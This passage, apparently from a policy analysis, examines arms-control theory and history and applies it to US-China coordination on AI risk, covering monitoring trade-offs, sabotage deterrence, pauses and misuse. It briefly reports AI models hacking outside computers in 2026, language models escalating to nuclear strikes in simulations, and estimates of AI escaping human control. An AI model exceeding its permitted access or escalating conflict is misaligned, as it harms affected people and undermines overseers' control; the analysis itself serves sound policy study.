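- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon;
- τ (tau) is the chance that the watching state detects a period of work that has not succeeded;
- k is the cost of one period's work;
- W is the value of the future to the cheating state if it gets the weapon;
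- V is the value of its future if the deal collapses and it has no weapon;
- S is what the two states together gain from the deal. If the disputed goods are worth 1 in each period, they are worth 1/(1 − δ) over all periods, and S is what remains after subtracting what each state would get without a deal.

The left side is what the cheating state risks losing, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating for one period. The deal ends if the work succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known, or if the work fails but the other state notices. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer, because if it offered more it would do better without the deal.

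With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1 and W − V = 3, cheating brings an expected profit of 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22 and an expected loss of 0.09 + 0.81τ. The deal holds if τ, the chance of detection in each period, is at least about 0.16. This minimum rises to about 0.49 if W − V doubles to 6, and falls to about 0.025 if S doubles instead.

The inequality suggests how beliefs about a danger could matter, though Coe and Vaynman do not discuss framings. If a government expects a weapon to give it a decisive lead, its W − V is large and its rival must watch it closely. Much weaker monitoring may be enough when a government expects an arms race to end badly for everyone, because it then sees a large S.

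However, V affects both sides of the inequality. Suppose the state that might cheat comes to fear the arms race, and its V falls by 1. S rises to 2, but W − V also rises to 4, since having the weapon now looks better by comparison. The required chance of detection falls only to about 0.08. If the weapon would be just as dangerous to a state that won the race, W also falls by 1, and the required chance falls to 0.025. On this reasoning, fear of catastrophe helps most when leaders believe that winning would not save them.

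The model also assumes that both states know all these values except whether the other is secretly arming. But real governments can both expect to win an arms race. Each then thinks it would do well without a deal, so a deal may seem to offer no further gain.

### What inspectors learn

If satellites and spies cannot provide a high enough τ, the state under suspicion can let inspectors in. Suppose they learned only whether it was arming. In the model some level of inspection would then always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon, and it would never have to be perfect. But because of the monitoring trade-off, the deal also has to meet a second condition, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement:

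1 + δW<sub>A</sub>(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W<sub>A</sub>(τ) is what the inspecting state could get by attacking or arming using what it has learned, and it rises as inspections become more thorough. The initial 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided. The remaining terms are what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. If the total exceeds what there is to share, at least one state will prefer to break the deal. With the numbers above, that happens once inspections improve the inspecting state's prospects by more than about 0.76 compared with having no deal.

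Inspections must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating but not so thorough that they invite an attack. Sometimes no level satisfies both conditions.

The naval treaties between the world wars are Coe and Vaynman's clearest evidence. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships. Such ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about a new battleship "from one source or another". Limits on aircraft were harder to check because factories making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors had managed to monitor Germany after 1919, but Britain refused to admit them at home. Its stocks of war material had run low, and the minister for the navy worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". If they did, France might have stopped believing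 that Britain could defend it. The Americans feared that inspections would teach Japan too much about their defences in the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman found little support in the official records for a different explanation, that governments limited the weapons they considered most offensive, because each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive. But monitoring doesn't explain why the powers wanted naval limits. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington research institute CNAS, says they mainly wanted to avoid an expensive race. Monitoring also doesn't explain why the treaties ended. Battleships were as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922, but political changes in Japan and Germany had led both countries to abandon naval limits.

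In Iraq the trade-off was severe. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He had suspended the programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The office that had hidden the weapons work also protected Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff could have learned how to get to him. Saddam had reason to fear this, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took his resistance to inspections as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

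Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off, but their evidence is not enough to show this. Washington was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and it might have kept trying even if inspectors had resolved its concerns about the weapons. They have better support for their argument that Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspectors even if it had nothing to hide.

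Officials understood the problem early in the Cold War. In a 1951 study, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal weapons, but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union did accept inspections under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which put none of its other forces at risk. However, Washington sometimes proposed inspections expecting Moscow to refuse, as in 1970 and 1984, so the failure of such a proposal does not prove that both sides wanted a deal.

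The trade-off explains well the deadlock over inspections in 1946 and the omission of underground tests from the 1963 test ban. The model can also explain why Washington accepted a ban on germ weapons without inspectors, since it thought a cheater would gain little. It is weaker on multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, when several American agencies thought they could monitor a ban but the White House preferred to keep its lead. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a bargain. But the other side has to agree to stay behind, which Brezhnev refused to do in 1973.

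### Political change in the rival state

Monitoring technology usually changes slowly, so it often can't explain why governments agree to arms control in one year and not the year before. Vaynman looks for the answer in the rival's domestic politics. A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or street unrest makes other governments less sure of what they knew about the country. In this account, that uncertainty is enough for them to agree, even if they don't think the country has become friendlier.

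Suppose a government would gain 2 from a deal if its rival complies and lose 3 if the rival cheats. If it thinks the chance of cheating is 90%, its expected loss is 2.5. Inspections that reduce the loss from cheating to 1, but lower its payoff by 0.2 either way, would still leave an expected loss of 0.9. Suppose a new leader then takes over in the rival state, and the government lowers its estimate of the chance of cheating to about 50%. The deal would still have an expected loss of 0.5 without inspections, but an expected gain of 0.3 with them.

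Vaynman calls this path "risking" and expects it to produce agreements with intrusive monitoring. Countries that already cooperate take another path, called "hedging". While they are sure of each other, informal restraint is less burdensome than a treaty. When one of them becomes less predictable, they write the arrangement down and add light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

Vaynman tested the theory in a doctoral dissertation by collecting agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences on arms control. As the theory predicts, their effect on monitoring depended on the two states' previous relations.

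These are average effects, so they allow for many exceptions. Leaders change far more often than states sign arms control agreements, so most changes of leader don't lead to one. Truman had been president for little more than a year when Baruch presented his plan. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in office for more than two years when they agreed on the hotline and the test ban, and the Cuban crisis explains the timing of those agreements better than a change of leader does.

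The theory also does little to explain which danger governments want to reduce. Uncertainty about a rival could make a deal worth trying whether the government fears an accident, a bankrupting arms race or a surprise attack. Gorbachev's concessions on the INF Treaty better fit Clary's finding, in *The politics of peace*, that economic crises generally give leaders a reason to conciliate their rivals, unless others in their own government can block them.

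### Which weapons states give up

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control has to be both desirable and feasible. Governments find it desirable when a weapon's military value is low compared with its "perceived horribleness", which covers needless suffering, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. It is feasible when the limits are clear to everyone, armies are able to keep to them, each side can check that the others comply, and only a few countries need to agree.

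Military value matters most in whether states accept limits on a weapon. CNAS points out that states have banned poison gas almost everywhere but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. It compares its list of factors with those of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who also put effectiveness first.

In wartime, fear of retaliation causes much of the restraint that people credit to treaties. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that when one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet without any treaty, after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it.

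Rules that armies can break by mistake are fragile. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint soon collapsed. Complete bans have usually survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. This may be one reason campaigners ask for complete bans and write the exceptions into the definitions of what is banned.

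Low military value seems to matter more for a ban than for a cap. The missile treaties limited some of the most valuable weapons ever built, but they mostly capped numbers, applied in peacetime and needed only two signatures.

These factors depend partly on framing, because the way people describe a weapon affects how horrible it seems. States banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, though CNAS admits it is not obvious why blinding someone is worse than killing them. A humanitarian framing can therefore make governments want a ban more, but it has rarely been enough when their armies thought they needed the weapon.

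The list is also easy to fit to past cases, because whenever states ban a weapon, one can say that its horribleness outweighed its usefulness. A proper test would measure both before the negotiations began. The American review of germ weapons in 1969 comes close to doing this for usefulness, because officials judged the weapons' value in private before there was a treaty.

### What counting treaties says about motives

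Larger datasets avoid the problem of choosing a few famous cases. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 in the database of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre into four levels of oversight: independent verification, members' own reports, consultation when somebody has a concern, and no oversight. Nearly 40% of the treaties had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

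The study came out of a two-day research event, and some of its classifications look doubtful. For example, it lists the SALT talks as an achievement of independent inspection, although the United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites to check compliance with those agreements. The broad pattern is probably sound, since the end of the Cold War led to several treaties with inspections within a few years.

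Its explanation is less certain. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires both sides to trust each other when they are vulnerable. Vaynman's theory implies almost the opposite, that rivals accept intrusive inspections because they doubt each other. Both accounts fit the years around 1990, when relations were improving and the Soviet Union was changing unpredictably, so a count of treaties by decade can't distinguish between them.

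A database of treaties cannot show why governments signed, because the strength of a treaty's inspections is a poor guide to what they feared. A treaty may lack strong inspections because its members trust one another or because inspection is impossible, and the database puts both kinds in the same category.

Vaynman's data come closer to capturing motives, because they record what was happening inside each country when it signed. But they don't include the countries' reasons for signing, and coding those for hundreds of negotiations would require private records from both sides.

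The nine cases offer more of those records, but they are too few to separate causes statistically. They are also not independent. The test ban helped prepare the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the landmine ban was a model for the ban on cluster munitions, and many of the same governments took part throughout. A motive that appears in several cases may partly reflect how US officials thought about arms control during the Cold War.

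## Which description of AI risk could sustain coordination

People who want governments to coordinate on AI describe the danger in four main ways: a rival may win the race, systems may cause accidents or escape human control, criminals or more states may misuse them, and AI weapons may harm civilians. Each description implies a different bargain. The older cases suggest that governments would agree most readily to warn each other of accidents and to keep dangerous tools from third parties, since the leading state could do both without giving up its lead. But such agreements might do little about dangers from the most capable systems.

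American officials worry about several of these dangers at once. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 security practitioners between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*, and 87% of them were current or former US government employees. Of those surveyed, 72% named misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from advanced AI, and 39% named people gradually ceding decisions to AI. There seems to be no comparable survey of Chinese officials.

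### A rival wins the race

The description of AI as a race has its strongest support in Washington. Trump has said that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (Pew Research Center, 2026). In September Bessent rejected a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in what OpenAI and Google told the government about AI policy, and argues that this language turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival. Some of the language may be tactical. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China analyst Samm Sacks calls it an "open secret" that mentioning China helps get almost anything done in Washington.

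Beijing competes hard too, but Chinese commentators often object to the word "race". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that it deepens mistrust between the two countries. In a post before the September talks, China's state television network called for separating "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition".

People mostly invoke an AI race to argue against limits, but two proposals use it as a basis for restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring bids for dominance by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop weapons that nobody else could defend against, and perhaps a way to disarm its nuclear rivals. Those rivals could not rely on its promises,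 so they would have good reason to sabotage the project first. They could hack its computers, cut off its supply of chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A government that expected this would have less to gain from seeking dominance.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. Governments would at first watch for this through espionage, and might later agree to track the location of chips and inspect data centres.

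Critics doubt that the threat would work. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues that a government may as well defy the threat, because it would lose its programme by giving in and would lose no more than that if saboteurs succeeded. They reply that even a determined government would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose less risky research methods to avoid an attack. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks self-improving AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years.

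*Against racing to AGI* (2025) broadly favours deterrence but argues that it would become dangerously unstable over time if laboratories become good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The threat of sabotage would also make inspections harder to accept. In 1946 Soviet leaders had reason to fear that inspectors' findings would serve as a target list. A government that openly threatens to bomb data centres would give its rival the same reason to hide its own. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to agreed verification, but the rival could just as easily respond by burying its data centres.

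The second proposal, from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), is more modest. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run (the computation that produces a new AI model) above an agreed size, but neither would have to stop training. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint office would compare them with chip counts and ask for access if something looked wrong. Each government would gain some protection against surprise.

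Large training runs are fairly easy to spot because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. But the same data centre may also do commercial and military work, so records released for monitoring could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers or how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley expects this form of the monitoring trade-off to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying will release less data, its rival will become more suspicious and ask for more access, and the request will look like more spying. Better AI analysis could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same records.

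Daley's bargain makes sense only while neither side is confident that a lead would last. If a small lead could become permanent, the leading country would lose by giving warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months. That looks temporary, which favours the bargain. But an official who expects AI to start improving itself soon could see seven months as decisive, so two governments with the same intelligence reports might reach opposite conclusions about whether to sign.

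### Systems cause accidents or escape control

More people in both Washington and Beijing can accept this description. Xi often says that AI must stay under human control, and Bessent has spoken of preventing misunderstandings. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party may fear a rogue American model more than a Chinese one, because it believes it controls its own laboratories. This is an American think tank's guess, but if it is right, Beijing has a selfish reason to care about the safety of AI developed in California.

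The American practitioners were worried too. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

Some accidents with AI resemble those the Cold War agreements dealt with. Software might misread radar data or recommend escalation in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models played national leaders and sometimes escalated suddenly, in rare cases as far as nuclear strikes. Governments can reduce this danger by restricting what they let AI do, without making it less capable. Among the practitioners, 96% wanted people to make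 any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed giving AI autonomous control of nuclear command systems.

A coded lock made a nuclear warhead safer without reducing its explosive power. There may be no equivalent safeguard against loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An AI system may become harder to control because it becomes more capable, in which case the safety measure would be to build it later or not at all.

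Whether that is so depends on how fast safety research advances compared with capability. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the chance of catastrophe per month, λ, as

λ = [h(F) + k(F)r]e<sup>−S</sup>

where

- F is the capability of the most advanced system;
- h(F) is the danger of having a system that capable in use;
- k(F) is the danger added by each step up in capability, and r is the speed of the advance;
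- S is accumulated safety knowledge.

Suppose the two terms in the brackets each start at 1% and S is zero, so the danger is 2% a month. In Gan's illustration, a year of safety research multiplies the danger by about 0.36. If the two terms still add up to 2% after that year, the danger falls to about 0.7% a month. If progress in capability has tripled their sum to 6%, the danger is about 2.1% a month, slightly higher than at the start. Governments could reduce the risk in the first case by sharing safety research while both raced ahead, but in the second case they would also have to slow down.

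Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had hacked outside computers, both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. They evidently thought the problem could be fixed. But none of the 42 people who answered the practitioner survey's cybersecurity section was highly confident that operators could regain control of a cyber system that had exceeded its limits, and 48% said regaining control would depend entirely on how its builders had set it up.

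Governments that framed the risk as one of accidents reached agreements quickly in the 1960s because they could keep their weapons and needed no inspectors. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing has the same advantages, whereas an agreement to slow down would restrict AI development itself and need roughly the same monitoring as a limit on the race. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how.

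Fear of disaster may also restrain an AI race less than it restrained nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile as

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the cost of disaster if it fails, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. With the invented values π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10, the prize must be worth at least 12. If D doubles to 20, it must be worth 22, so a more terrible war makes attack less tempting. In the paper's model of an AI race, D drops out of the calculation. A government that waits does not make disaster less likely, because its rival carries on.

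This result assumes that one country's restraint has no effect on the risk. That seems too strong when only two countries lead, since a rival under less pressure might take more care. The result also concerns a government acting alone, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a joint moratorium on superintelligence as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI. The paper cites the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 as one sign of progress, but the declaration set no limits on AI.

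### How long a limit on AI could last

Gan asks how long each government would have to respond if the two agreed to pause and the other secretly resumed. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader. Both keep adding computers during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could move. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to catch up.

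A shorter response time requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases.

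These dates depend on assumed values, including the benefits each country gets from a pause, so they are not forecasts. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets. Including that risk would probably shorten the agreement further. The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. A treaty that froze AI models but let both sides keep buying chips would become harder to enforce every year.

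A pause also needs a way to end. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and found that none had a way to determine whether it had served its purpose. Their provisions for ending mostly cover members who want to leave early. An AI agreement could expire on a fixed date, which is easy to verify, but companies would spend the last months preparing to race. It could instead last until experts judge AI safe, but governments may not accept that judgment.

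Finke recommends combining the two. The limit would run for a fixed period, and a new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions for developing AI safely. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a very large data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. The withdrawal clause would make the agreement easier to sign but easier to leave, as a similar clause did for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

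### Criminals, terrorists and other states misuse AI

The United States and China might share an interest in preventing misuse by third parties, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. In August Bessent previewed an agenda that reportedly included keeping powerful models from non-state groups, and Xi has spoken of working together to prevent misuse. But the two governments may mean different things by misuse. Many of the American practitioners who ranked misuse by adversaries first had China itself in mind.

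Biological weapons are the most discussed example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that 70% of respondents to the practitioner survey said AI already makes them meaningfully easier to develop. This surprised one of the discussants, because biologists who build such AI models or work in laboratories agree about this much less.

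James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that an agreement on AI and biological weapons could take two forms. Leaders could promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, or governments could set performance thresholds for AI models, much as an existing export-control group restricts missiles by range and payload. He thinks both are premature because the leaders are busy with other things and nobody yet knows which thresholds would stay meaningful. He also points out that biological weapons are unpredictable and hard to use, and that AI does not change this.

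The first form would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans such weapons whatever tools their makers use, and nobody could check compliance with either. The second is more promising because it resembles the suppliers' controls in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts only about two dozen frontier laboratories across the two countries, so there are few suppliers to control.

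Open-weight models are the main difficulty. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, whereas a country that exports uranium can stop the next shipment. Chinese companies have made open-weight models central to their business abroad, and Beijing promotes them as a form of openness.

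A suppliers' bargain is still possible, but it would have to apply before models are released. Both governments would need to test new models for dangerous abilities and hold back those that crossed a threshold. Compliance would be fairly easy to monitor, since anyone can download a published model and test it. The Chinese television post mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, which leaves some room for such a bargain. Some experts also took a speech by Xi about keeping AI "secure and controllable" as a hint that China might restrict its open models.

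But China would be giving up part of a commercial strategy, while most leading American companies already keep their best models closed. Beijing could reasonably see the proposal as an American attempt to remove cheap competitors. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the talks cover misuse but leave out open-source policy and export controls. That would make the talks easier to start, but open-source policy is the decision that matters most for misuse.

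### AI weapons harm civilians

The humanitarian description has more support among governments than any other, but talks in Geneva produced only a promise to keep drafting. This description suggests a rule that a person must control each attack, and monitoring that rule would require checking how an army's software behaves in use. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, but that no equivalent test exists for AI.

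American practitioners were more open to this kind of agreement than their government has been. In the survey, 61% said the United States should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed it. Some of the rest doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement.

Public fear of AI may not help campaigners as much as they hope. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports that in a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, those who saw AI as risky were more likely to support military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This may be because people who call AI risky also think it is powerful and do not want their own army to go without it. The strongest reason to expect failure is still that the armies with the most to give up think they need these weapons, as seen in Geneva.

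### Does the wording change what people support?

The most direct experiment is an old one, published in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Groups of Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China. One was that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and a third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all. The whole survey had 2,000 respondents, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*.

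Only the Musk message had a clear effect. It led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, but did not clearly increase support for cooperation with China. The Hawking message also warned of war, so the difference between the two may have come from the speaker or the exact wording. Many respondents also saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. Among those who wanted cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment.

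Recent polls seem to disagree partly because people can want both American leadership in AI and stricter rules until a poll makes them choose. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters who had to choose preferred stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it important for the United States to lead, so a Republican president's voters may support the race more than the country as a whole does.

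People can also support safety without supporting a treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations that differed in several features. People chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Respondents in five countries also preferred international rules. But in the two countries that matter most for a bargain, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The experiment did not test whether talk of a race would have changed these answers.

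A vivid crisis might change expectations of cooperation, but the evidence is weak. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study with only 42 participants, reading about an AI-driven conflict raised the average estimated chance of a robust US-Chinese pause from 13% to 19%. The study did not measure whether participants wanted a pause.

There is less evidence on officials, and none of it comes from tests of wording. The practitioner survey recorded opinions only once, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, helped fund it. Even so, practitioners rated testing the most effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe and international coordination the least effective. The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot show whether that incident changed practitioners' opinions.

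Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that leaders negotiate seriously only once the danger of having no agreement feels real to them, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis. He doubts that lesser scares had much effect. The events of 2026 fit this view so far. After the July break-in, Trump and Xi agreed to warn each other about incidents but accepted no limits on what their countries' companies build.

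### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat. American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore the rules. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. Dodge and Hochberg think verification is nearly impossible, and would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people.

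The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that a state can cheat on an agreement in secret, and an agreement that depended on promises about software would invite such cheating. But some cheating was much easier to spot, like the radar at Krasnoyarsk. A huge data centre is also easier to detect than a germ laboratory, though the software running inside it is not. Denying China chips may slow Chinese AI laboratories, but it gives Washington no warning of their accidents and does nothing about American ones, and Dodge and Hochberg do not address this limit.

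Other critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading from the start. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it and lists the usual objections: AI has countless civilian uses, it is hard to detect, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) rates AI as less favourable than past arms control on most of eight dimensions, though this is one author's judgment in a preliminary paper. Hatz argues that the differences can make the comparison useful, because they show which nuclear solutions would fail for AI. One example is the difference between a coded lock on a nuclear weapon and a safer AI model.

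A third objection is that companies now matter more than states. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Private companies do lead in AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. But in 2026 the US government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. Even if companies move first, Washington can stop them when it wants to, and Beijing has at least as much power over its own. It is less clear why either government would want to stop a company that is helping it win.

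### Wider appeals

On 9 November 2026, six governments, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures may matter more than those of the six governments, because the companies could start sharing alerts without waiting for a treaty.

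Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal will test whether a general warning of common danger can get states to agree on controls for AI, which it failed to do for atomic weapons in 1946. James Lewis argues that each additional participant makes a meaningful agreement harder to reach, and he would not start at the UN. Middle powers avoided that problem with landmines by going ahead without the great powers. The same approach would probably do less to restrain AI, because few middle powers have a frontier AI laboratory, whereas many had mines to destroy.
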